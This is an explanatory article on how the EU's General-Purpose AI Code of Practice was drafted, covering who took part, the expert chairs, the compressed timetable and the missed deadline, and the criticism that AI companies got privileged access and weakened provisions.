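# How the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was drafted, and what critics said of the process

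## Who wrote the Code and how others could take part

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that AI companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen unpaid independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, and about a thousand registered participants could comment on their drafts. The Code concerns general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is called a provider. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, organised the drafting and now enforces the Act's rules on these models.

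### Why the law left the detail to a code

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act focused on AI systems with particular uses and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added duties for providers of these models during the negotiations, which ended in a compromise in December 2023. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to downstream providers (the companies that build its model into their own systems), adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to such models. The articles setting out these duties are broad and do not specify which tests to run or how much documentation is enough.

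EU product law usually fills that kind of gap with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The AI Act also relies heavily on these standards, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. But the duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, expected standards no earlier than August 2027. The Code was meant to cover the period in between.

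The Code has less legal force than commentators often suppose. Under Article 53(4), which appears in full on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Only the standard brings "the presumption of conformity", which means that a company that follows it is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers unless an authority can show otherwise. Following the Code gives a company a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the AI Office still has to judge that argument. An early version of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act explainer wrongly said that following a code would bring the presumption until standards were published.

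In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarified in a recital that codes have "limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". For that reason, it also removed the Commission's power under the 2024 Act to approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". The Code's own text, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, similarly states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Providers that do not follow the Code can show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

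Although the Code has limited effect, one of its stated aims is to let the AI Office assess the providers that choose to rely on it. Its wording and who wrote it therefore matter a good deal for those companies.

### From a closed process to an open one

The Act allows broad participation in drafting codes but does not require it. *Article 56*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, obliges the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" the drawing up of codes. The AI Office "may invite" all providers and national authorities to participate, while civil society organisations, industry, academia, downstream providers and independent experts "may support the process". The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 116* is even looser, providing that the AI Office "could, where appropriate, consult" civil society and other experts. However, the AI Office and the AI Board, a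 body of member-state representatives, must aim to ensure that codes take due account of the interests of everyone concerned, "including affected persons".

The wording of Article 56 puts providers first but gives nobody a right to take part. The AI Office therefore had to choose who would participate, and under the article it could have defended a process with only companies or one with a thousand participants.

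The Commission seems to have leaned at first towards involving only AI providers. In July 2024 a group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had helped to draft the AI Act, wrote to object. According to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024), they had understood that the Commission would "initially involve only interested providers", and they feared that the companies would then "define concrete practices on their own terms". They wanted civil society, academics and other businesses involved as well.

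ANSA, an Italian news agency, carried the story on 11 July. On 30 July the AI Office opened a call for participants to all of those groups. It did not explain the change in the call, so the letter's influence is uncertain, though the timing suggests that pressure of this kind had some effect.

The MEPs worried about the start of the process because the first draft determines what everyone argues about later. The new design addressed this fairly directly, since the first draft would now be based on a public consultation that anyone could answer. It still kept part of the provider-first idea by giving the companies separate workshops.

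### The terms of entry

In the European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest*, the office set a different test for each kind of applicant:

- Providers had to show existing or planned operations in the EU. A company with no EU business could qualify if it had released a model elsewhere and had taken genuine steps towards, for example, an EU establishment or legal representative.
- Downstream providers and industry associations faced a similar test and also had to document a legitimate interest in the Code.
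- Academics and independent experts needed proven expertise in at least one of the topics. They did not need any presence in the EU, and they took part as individuals, not for their employers.
- Civil society organisations, rightsholders' organisations and similar bodies needed an actual presence in the EU, a legitimate interest, and evidence that they represented a wider group that the Code would affect. The AI Office advised any organisation that spoke only for itself to work through a representative body.

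Every organisation also had to be in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbyists.

These tests were uneven. A foreign AI company could qualify on the basis of its plans, while a foreign civil society group could not take part as an organisation, though its researchers could apply as individual experts. The AI Office justified this by saying that the Act is a law about the EU's internal market and that the Code affects such organisations only if they are present there. That reasoning is adequate for a collecting society but less convincing for a group that studies large-scale risks from AI, because its knowledge depends little on where it has an office.

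Those who passed joined the Plenary, the full body of participants, which met only online. They could join any number of its four working groups. The plan was to hold a kick-off meeting, produce a first draft, and then run three drafting rounds in which participants could comment at a working-group meeting or in writing within two weeks. Providers, as the "main addressees" of the Code, would also meet the lead experts in a workshop during each round. The AI Office committed to making those discussions transparent to the other participants, for example by writing minutes and sharing them with the whole Plenary. Member states could take part separately through the AI Board, and public bodies that work on AI risk could attend as observers.

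The AI Office expected participants to look for common ground but did not provide for a vote. The one formal step reserved for providers came at the closing Plenary, where they could state whether they intended to use the Code.

The European Commission published similar figures for how many people took part, but they count different groups. *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) puts attendance at the first meeting, on 30 September 2024, at nearly 1,000, drawn from providers, downstream providers, other industry, civil society, academia and independent experts. The Commission's web page on the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), gives much the same number for eligible respondents to the call, meaning those who met the entry requirements, and later refers to "more than 1000 participants". The "around 1000 stakeholders" in the Commission's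 *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) include member-state representatives and observers, who joined the process by separate routes.

The figure of almost 430 that often appears beside these is the number of submissions to the public consultation. A figure of roughly 400 organisations also circulates. A count of organisations would be lower than a count of participants because academics and independent experts registered as individuals. A later total of 1,400 matches none of the Commission's figures above. Apart from the consultation figure, these numbers count people or organisations with access and don't show how many ever sent in a comment.

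### The thirteen authors

The AI Office appointed the lead experts, the Chairs and Vice-Chairs, from among the academics and independent experts who had volunteered through the call. It looked for expertise in the subject, for the ability to run a large consultation, and for independence. On the last point the rule was that a candidate must have no financial or other interest that could affect their "independence, impartiality and objectivity". Candidates had to declare any direct or indirect interests, and the AI Office reserved the option of publishing the declarations without promising to. A past job in the industry was no bar: Alexander Zacherl, one of the Vice-Chairs, had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The European Commission added that it had also aimed for geographical diversity and gender balance. It announced these thirteen, with the countries shown:

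| Working group | Chairs | Vice-Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (Spain), transparency; Alexander Peukert (Germany), copyright | Rishi Bommasani (US), transparency; Céline Castets-Renard (France), copyright |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald (Austria) | Marta Ziosi (Italy); Alexander Zacherl (Germany) |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (Canada) | Daniel Privitera (Italy and Germany); Nitarshan Rajkumar (Canada) |
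| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake (Netherlands) | Markus Anderljung (Sweden); Anka Reuel (Germany) |

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, was the best known of them. Schaake had been a member of the European Parliament, and Peukert is a professor of copyright law. Nine of the thirteen sat in the three groups on systemic risk, whose work concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, and the other four covered everything that applies to all providers.

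The Chairs, Vice-Chairs and participants were all unpaid. The AI Office had warned candidates to expect weekly work and intensive stretches from September 2024 to April 2025. Unpaid work removes one possible source of influence over the drafters, but it also favours people whose employers will cover their time. Among the participants, that probably means company staff more than people from small charities. The AI Office hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to help with logistics, according to Euronews (2025), which also reported complaints about the consultancies' business ties.

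The Chairs and Vice-Chairs wrote the drafts, which the European Commission published under the label "written by independent experts". The Commission describes the final Code as three "separately authored" chapters. In the call, the AI Office gave itself oversight of the whole process and asked the second working group to start its list of systemic risks from the Office's own proposal. The Office also helped judge whether the finished Code was adequate. The Chairs and Vice-Chairs were independent of the companies, but their independence from the AI Office, which appointed them, is harder to establish because the call has no rule on what should happen if they and the Office disagreed about the text.

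Before the AI Office had named the chairs, Zenner and Kutterer (2024) wrote in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* that the chairs' "expertise and vision" would be crucial. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reports that three MEPs questioned the timing of the appointments and the leaders' international expertise.

Ten of the thirteen are listed under an EU country, but seven had posts at universities in the United States, Canada or Britain, three of them at Stanford. One can object that people who work outside the EU should not write detailed rules for its market. The reply is that few people anywhere know the subject. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker called an expert-driven process "pretty key" to what they considered a major success, arguing that few people know about frontier AI and fewer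 still know how to manage its risks.

That is a good argument for the three groups on systemic risk. It is much weaker for copyright, where authors' and publishers' organisations have plenty of expertise of their own. And while it supports including experts among the Code's drafters, it doesn't justify having only experts.

A better reason for a single small team may be that the participants disagreed. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), pointed out that providers, other businesses and civil society groups differed over which solutions the Code should promote. Somebody had to choose between them, and a thousand people in an online meeting could hardly have agreed on a text line by line.

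### What happened to a comment

Participants could comment on the text but could not write any of it. For example, a writers' association that thought a copyright measure in the second draft was too weak could say so, but could not redraft the measure itself.

The Commission published that draft in December 2024 and opened an online survey the same day, where the association could set out its objection in writing. In January it could also attend the online meeting of working group 1. Participants there submitted questions and comments through Slido, a web tool that ranks them by audience votes. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, harshly criticised this in *Coded for Privileged Access*. It wrote that for participants other than the big providers, taking part in the workshops was mostly limited to "emoji-based upvoting of questions and comments"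 (quoted in Euronews, 2025).

The complaint comes from a campaigner and is about the live meetings; the written survey was open to everybody. It still has some merit, because an upvote shows that other people in the meeting share a concern but can't convey an argument. Upvoting also suits a sector that attends in large numbers better than a specialist who has spotted a technical mistake.

The following week, the Chairs met the providers in workshops and also met the AI Board's subgroup on general-purpose AI. A summary Plenary closed the round. The Chairs and Vice-Chairs then used the survey answers, the working-group discussions and the separate meetings to write the third draft, which came out in March 2025.

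Under the AI Office's loose standard for this step, the final Code "should reflect the different submissions as far as possible" while still putting the law into effect convincingly. The call did not require the authors to answer comments or explain why they rejected them. When the third draft came out, the European Commission said that its improvements were based on feedback on the second, and that the copyright section kept its core measures "in a simplified and clearer form". Our writers' association could compare the two drafts to see whether its measure had become stronger or weaker, but could not tell from the text whether the authors had considered its objection and rejected it, or had found a provider's argument more persuasive.

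Some participants came to distrust the drafting process. In April 2025 the European Writers' Council, itself a participant, called the procedures "flawed and AI-industry favoring" in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). By then the Chairs had already announced plans for extra workshops for civil society organisations and downstream industry, to allow "even more targeted interactions" in what was meant to be the last round.

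## The timetable and the missed deadline

The Chairs had very little time for the extra workshops they announced in March 2025. Article 56(9) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, required codes of practice to be "ready at the latest by 2 May 2025", nine months after the Act came into force. The Commission published the Code on 10 July, 69 days late and 23 days before the duties it explains began to apply on 2 August.

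The AI Office had planned to finish on time. The European Commission's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* describes four drafting rounds running until April 2025. But preparation took up a good part of the nine months. The European Commission (2024) first gave the public six weeks, until 10 September 2024, to answer its consultation. It then moved the closing date to 18 September, the date on the form that Homo Digitalis (2024), a Greek digital rights group, filled in. The Chairs began work in October. When their first draft came out in mid-November, 105 of the 274 days between the Act's entry into force and the deadline had passed.

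| Text | Published | Written comments due | Days to comment | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | 30 July 2024 | 18 September 2024 | 50 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 | – |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | – | – | – |

The submission counts come from the opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), so they stop at the second round.

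The third draft was late. In December the European Commission had promised it for the week of 17 February, in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). On the Friday of that week the Commission announced on its website that the draft would come at the end of the month or in early March, as Agence Europe reported in *Publication of third version of European AI Code of Practice postponed* (2025). The Chairs wanted to make sure the text reflected the feedback and was legally robust, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article on ai-regulation.com. The delay of about three weeks left 52 days for the last round before the legal deadline, instead of 74.

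### Time to read and time to answer

Participants had ten working days to comment on the first draft, and the working groups met on four of them. They had 27 days for the second draft, but these ran across Christmas and New Year, so an office that closed on 24 December and reopened on 6 January again had ten working days. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* estimates that the second draft was twice as long as the first.

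The meetings were also poorly timed. The working groups discussed the second draft from 13 to 17 January, with one meeting a day, but written comments were due on the 15th. The governance meeting took place on the 16th and the copyright meeting on the 17th, too late for participants to use what they heard in their written comments. The November schedule was more sensible, because the meetings ended on the 22nd, six days before comments closed.

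The Chairs and Vice-Chairs had just as little time. Comments on the first draft closed on 28 November and the second draft came out 21 days later, so they had 354 submissions to read at about 17 a day, including weekends. In those three weeks they also wrote the new draft and briefed the AI Board and a group of MEPs. They had 55 days for the comments on the second draft, or about six submissions a day. Keeping to the February date would have raised that to about ten.

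These averages show that time was short, particularly in December, but they don't measure how carefully anyone read. Thirteen people could divide the submissions between them, some comments presumably arrived before the closing date, and a submission might be one paragraph or thirty pages. Drafters could also ignore a good argument as easily with two months as with three weeks.

In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the Chairs blamed the "short timeframe" for the limited scope of their revisions and warned that where the text had not changed, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". The second draft may therefore have left some first-round comments for later because the Chairs had not had time to address them.

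Lack of time also affected the content of the first two drafts. The Chairs had intended to attach key performance indicators to the measures, to test whether a company was keeping its commitments. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they attributed the missing indicators partly to time constraints. The second draft included some preliminary examples and gave the same explanation for the gaps. In the third draft, the Chairs dropped the indicators, told participants not to expect them in the final Code, and said that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The drafts support lack of time as a cause only for the first two rounds. By the third, the Chairs may have changed their minds, or the providers may have persuaded them to.

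If nobody sent more than one submission per draft, about a third of the roughly one thousand participants commented in writing on each of the first two drafts. The longer comment period over Christmas drew slightly fewer submissions than the shorter one in November, possibly because of the holiday, though groups may also have tired of the process or started to write jointly.

### Complaints from opposite sides

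CCIA, an industry association that represents large technology companies, objected early to the timetable. In *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, on its Disruptive Competition Project blog, it complained that participants had "only 10 days" to comment on the first draft. The official window was 14 days, so CCIA was presumably counting working days. It also doubted that the experts could take account of hundreds of responses in two weeks (they ended up having three), and called it "unreasonable" to ask for comments over the end-of-year holidays.

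CCIA had an interest in a slower process because it also wanted several measures removed from the draft. But its arithmetic was broadly right, and the Chairs' admissions a few weeks later supported it.

The European Writers' Council (EWC) wanted a much stricter Code than CCIA did, but it attacked the procedure too. Its published complaints are more about secrecy and favouritism than haste. In *EWC'S Position on the GPAI Code of Practice and the Template* (2025), Nina George, the EWC's commissioner for political affairs, called the procedure "a pseudo-democratic illusion". The document also gives an idea of what the pace meant for a small organisation, as three EWC officers covered all four working groups on behalf of 53 member organisations in 35 countries.

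An organisation with one policy officer was worse off, because in the week of 13 January that person would have had a meeting every day from Monday to Friday and a written submission due on the Wednesday. A large company could send a different person to each meeting while a lawyer and an engineer wrote the comments. Speed favours large policy teams mainly because they can divide the work in this way. A small organisation could skip some of the working groups, but it would then give up its say on those parts of the Code.

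Umbrella bodies also need to send the draft to their members and wait for replies before they can speak for them, which leaves very little time for writing in a window of ten working days. CCIA has to consult its members too, and big companies can be slow to approve a text, but they are less likely to lack people who can read it.

A slower process would not necessarily have been fairer. Small groups needed more time with each draft, but more months of meetings would have meant more unpaid work for them and more time for well-funded lobbyists to make their case. Corporate Europe Observatory made a similar point when companies called for the Act itself to be delayed, describing "Delay. Pause. Deregulate." as the lobbying playbook of the big technology companies (The Star, *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules*, 2025).

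### The case for hurrying

The reply to all these complaints is that legislators, not the AI Office, chose the date. They had a reason to choose it because, as CSIS points out, a Code finished in spring would give providers time to prepare before August. A Code published on 2 May would have given them 92 days instead of the 23 they got.

The lack of a Code was also one reason that Google, Meta, the French AI company Mistral and several EU governments, among others, called in early July for the Act to be delayed, according to Claims Journal's *EU* (2025). The Commission refused. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told a press briefing on 4 July that there was "no stop the clock", as IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports. Companies had some protection if the Code was late, because the AI Office could not enforce the rules until a year after they began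 to apply.

However, missing the 2 May deadline had no consequence comparable to missing the August one. Under Article 56(9), the Commission could write common rules itself if no code was ready by August. The AI Office therefore had some slack after 2 May, and it used more than two months of it. With hindsight, it could have allowed three or four weeks for the first draft, but it could hardly have announced a schedule in 2024 that would miss a legal deadline in 2025.

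The Chairs also seem to have wanted more time. They wrote in the opening statements of all three drafts that "additional time for consultation and deliberation" would be needed. In November this may have meant only the rounds still to come. In the March draft it reads more like a request for an extension, since only one round was left and the Chairs acknowledged that the text still lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version.

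### What happened in the extra weeks

The AI Office explained the delay in a notice to participants, quoted in LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025). It said it had prioritised "extended feedback cycles (as requested by all stakeholders)" and wanted to give people four weeks to respond to a consultation on its guidelines, a separate document about how the rules on general-purpose models apply. In *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025), an AI Office official gave much the same reason, saying the Commission had received requests to keep the consultations open for longer.

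Others explained the delay differently. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice*, attributed it to work on aligning the Code with the guidelines and to efforts to win major AI companies' support while the US government was applying pressure. A CCIA policy manager told Haeck (2025), in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*, that debates outside the Act's scope had taken up months.

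These accounts are largely compatible. The US Mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter in April criticising the third draft. Rightsholders were also unhappy with it, and Spain wanted a comprehensive revision, according to *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* from STM, an association of academic publishers. It is quite believable that nearly everybody asked for more time, though for opposite purposes.

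The Commission published no fourth draft for comment, though one would expect a fourth draft or a new survey if the extra weeks had gone mainly on gathering feedback from everyone. In the Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, CCIA had described the March text as the last one open to stakeholder feedback, and STM found after the postponement that there was still no date for further formal comments. The official deadline for comments on the third draft was 30 March, 102 days before the Code came out. The comment periods for the three drafts totalled 60 days.

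In March, the final version was expected to bring "only relatively minor tweaks", according to MLex's *AI model providers see almost-final draft of EU code of practice* (2025). Some participants thought the eventual changes were more substantial. On 4 July, six days before publication, the European Writers' Council and a number of human and civil rights organisations protested against the removal of public transparency provisions. They were responding to a Commission presentation of the changes, as the council's *Code of Practice* (2025) records. The council later acknowledged, however, that the final wording was stricter than in earlier drafts, with binding commitments in place of "best efforts".

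On the whole, the extra weeks narrowed participation, because the text kept changing after most participants had lost the means to comment on it. Most of the Plenary got no new draft to read during the delay, and they could not plan around it because the Commission had not given them a publication date, according to Stieffatre in *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'*. George alleged that the AI companies were better placed, and had received the final draft before even the member states saw it. The additional workshops that the Chairs had planned for civil society and downstream companies did widen participation, as did the consultation on the guidelines, although that was about a different text. The delay also gave the Chairs more time to work on the Code, which participants on all sides had reason to want.

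## The separate access given to AI companies

Well before the final text was due, some participants believed that the AI companies could see more of the drafting than they could. They believed this mainly because the companies had separate workshops, which the AI Office had announced from the start. In April 2025, two campaign groups argued that this access had weakened the Code.

### The workshops and the missing minutes

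The first provider workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), it was held so that the Code's main addressees could discuss it directly with the people writing it. The Chairs led the discussion with guiding questions, some of which could come from the companies' answers to the public consultation. Other participants had also answered the consultation, but they had no comparable meeting until the working groups met in November, after the first draft had come out. More provider workshops followed in later rounds.

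The Chairs had reason to question the providers, who have to carry out the measures and know how the models work. A Chair who wants to know whether a safety test takes a day or a month has to ask somebody who has run one. But that doesn't obviously justify excluding everybody else from the meetings, since an outside researcher might have noticed when a company was exaggerating a difficulty.

The "high-level" minutes that the AI Office had promised the whole Plenary could have partly made up for this. The workshops ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it, so the minutes would not have shown which company asked for what. But a writers' association could still have learned from them which measures the companies opposed and what arguments they used.

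Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the minutes. The Commission did not answer the group's questions before publication. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier afterwards denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement, which offered providers workshops in addition to the working groups. His quoted reply also did not mention the minutes, although pointing to them would have easily rebutted the complaint. The claim that they were missing comes from unnamed sources but is probably right, at least up to the end of April 2025.

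### What the campaigners found

On 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory published its investigation with LobbyControl, a German group that also campaigns against corporate influence. The two groups interviewed people involved in the process, some of them anonymously, and analysed confidential lobby papers that Google and Microsoft had submitted to EU member states. Both groups already held firm views about big technology companies. They quoted mostly critics from civil society and the arts, and no Chairs or providers. However, several interviewees spoke under their own names, and the European Writers' Council confirmed that two of its officers had taken part.

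According to the investigation, fifteen of the workshop invitees, nearly half of the total, were US companies. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The European invitees included Mistral and the Finnish company SiloAI.

Many of the other criticisms were about small practical obstacles for everyone else. Participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion. Sources said that the organisers occasionally avoided controversial questions, even though other participants had voted for those questions. Nicole Pfister Fetz, the secretary general of the European Writers' Council, could not get anyone to give her a full list of the individual participants, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

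Without the list, the small groups that most needed to share the work had more trouble forming alliances. The big companies already knew each other and had trade associations to coordinate through. The AI Office may have had privacy reasons for withholding the list.

Civil society organisations had asked for a workshop of their own, and got one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said the organisers told them at the workshop that "only minor changes" would be possible. The providers' first workshop came before any text existed, so this difference in timing is probably more serious than the difference in the number of meetings.

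Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) records that others outside the companies praised the process as inclusive but complained that its speed and the technical knowledge it required made it hard to follow.

### The consultants

The investigation also looked at Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS, the contractors that helped the AI Office run the process. An earlier report had said that Wavestone, the lead partner, had no clients that provided general-purpose models. The campaigners found that Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and had given it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code. Accenture, a consultancy that describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, who pay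 between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

Whether this mattered depends on what the contractors did. Insiders said that they managed relations with participants, handled communications, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments before these went into the drafting. The last task is the most sensitive, because thirteen unpaid people with hundreds of submissions to read would have relied on good summaries. However, nobody has pointed to a summary that was slanted towards a provider. Wavestone declined to say which tasks the consortium had carried out.

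Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, told them such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought they could be a political problem without being illegal, and wanted to know whether the contractors had declared them and whether the Commission had checked.

The two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported on 3 June that they accused the Commission of failing to respond to their concerns. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, they argued in the complaint that the Commission should reject any contractor with a vested commercial interest. In a somewhat similar case in 2020, an earlier Ombudsman found that the Commission should have been "more vigilant" before hiring the asset manager BlackRock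 for a study on banking supervision, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been "more vigilant" in the 'BlackRock' case*. The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint about the Code.

### Who saw the last version

At the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious charge in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that a few leading US companies had been given bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Paul Nemitz was a director at the Commission until he retired that year, and Amin Oueslati worked at The Future Society, an AI governance organisation.

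If they were right, this access gave companies a much greater advantage than the workshops had. Everyone could read the three drafts that providers discussed there in private, but a company with the unpublished June text could ask for changes that no one else knew to oppose.

The charge is plausible but unproven. Nemitz and Oueslati cite no document or witness for it in their opinion piece. Nina George of the European Writers' Council made a similar allegation about the final draft, which lends the charge some support, though she may have heard it from the same people. The Commission also had a motive, because it wanted the big companies to sign.

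### Did the access change the text?

The campaigners' strongest evidence is two changes between the second and third drafts. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models would have to assess. It also required providers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on third-party datasets, checking whether the material had been lawfully acquired. Google and Microsoft objected to both provisions, and the third draft weakened them.

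| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the compulsory list of systemic risks | On a list of other risks "for potential consideration" | Not on the compulsory list, but providers must look for further systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights |
| Third-party datasets | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No separate measure |

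Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the two companies used identical wording to ask for the change on discrimination, and took this as proof that they had coordinated their positions. They may have, or both may have copied a paragraph from a trade association. They made the request before the third draft came out, and they got the change.

Some of the companies' papers are public because German law makes lobbyists file them in a parliamentary register. Microsoft sent a two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, to the German economics ministry on 10 February 2025, according to its register entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). Microsoft asked the drafters to delete two copyright measures, arguing that they would reverse the burden of proof. The campaigners quoted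 nearly the same phrase from the confidential papers. A week later, in *AI Act Code of Practice*, a one-page paper for members of the German parliament, Google complained about "unclear" due-diligence checks on datasets. These two papers support the copyright half of the campaigners' account, but neither mentions discrimination, so that half rests on the documents the campaigners saw.

The evidence from the final text is mixed. The dataset measure disappeared. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, count five copyright measures in the final Code, none of which covers third-party datasets. Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance of authors' organisations, complains in its *Erste Einschätzung des finalen Code of Practice* (2025) that the drafters did not adopt its proposals on the burden of proof. But the European Writers' Council, which was also critical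 of the process, found the final wording stricter than before in other respects. According to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*, Google thought the final version came closer to Europe's economic goals but still objected to departures from EU copyright law.

The companies also lost some arguments. Microsoft wanted "harmful manipulation" moved to one of the optional lists as well, as it wrote in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which it sent to the ministry in April 2025, but it stayed compulsory in the final Code. Several months earlier, after the providers' first workshop, CCIA Europe (2024) called it "perplexing" that the second draft was worse in critical areas than the first. Providers did not all want the same thing. Hugging Face, which was on the list of workshop invitees, criticised the third draft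 for cutting the information about training data that downstream providers would receive.

So the companies won some important changes, but not necessarily in the workshops, because they had other ways to make their case. Google's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), another entry in the German register, lists an 11-page paper sent to the economics ministry on the day of the first provider workshop. A 102-page paper followed on 15 January 2025, the day comments on the second draft were due. Member states had their own meetings with the Chairs through the AI Board, so arguments sent to a ministry in Berlin could reach the drafters through those meetings.

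Because the Code was voluntary, providers could also refuse to sign it. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke", so the drafters had to give them "enough to get them to sign". Meta had said in February 2025, before the third draft, that it would not sign. Providers would have had this leverage even without the workshops.

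### Other reasons for the changes

Pressure from the US government is one alternative explanation. The best-known example is the letter from the US Mission to the EU, but it arrived in April, so it can't explain what the Chairs published in March. Earlier pressure might explain it. In February, Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that regulation could kill the AI industry, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs in response to European fines and taxes on technology companies.

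The Commission's change of direction fits the dates better. At the same Paris summit, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Marcelin and Apraxine describe a tension between turning the Act's duties into technical rules and trying to simplify them. The Chairs were independent, but the AI Office that oversaw their work was part of the Commission, which now wanted lighter rules. The two explanations overlap, though, since the companies had also lobbied for lighter rules.

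The legal explanation deserves more attention than the campaigners gave it. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports that the drafters seem to have relied on this definition to leave human rights risks off the compulsory list, which now held only four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The argument has some force because discrimination does not depend on advanced capabilities. A recruitment tool built on a weak model can discriminate against thousands of applicants. The AI Office had also noted in the second draft that the Act itself defines systemic risk and that the Office's own guidelines might be a better place for the subject.

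The same definition, as quoted by Verfassungsblog (2025), also mentions negative effects on "fundamental rights". *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, adds that the Act's recitals refer to international approaches that count harmful bias and discrimination among the risks. It argues that advanced models amplify old risks because so many applications depend on them. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), a group of current and former MEPs called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a code to narrow what legislators had agreed.

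Both readings are defensible, so the Chairs could have moved discrimination off the list without any company asking them to. But it is odd that manipulation stayed on it. Microsoft argued that manipulation was not specific to high-impact capabilities either, and the drafters seem to have accepted much the same argument for discrimination. They may have had a good reason to treat the two risks differently, but the Chairs cannot easily explain it now, because they signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's approval.

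The legal explanation is simpler for the dataset checks, because the Act requires a policy for complying with copyright law but doesn't mention checks on other people's datasets. A cautious lawyer might have cut the measure for that reason alone. All of these causes probably contributed, and the companies' lobbying played a part in most of them. Nobody has shown that the workshops had a separate effect.

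### Who was outnumbered

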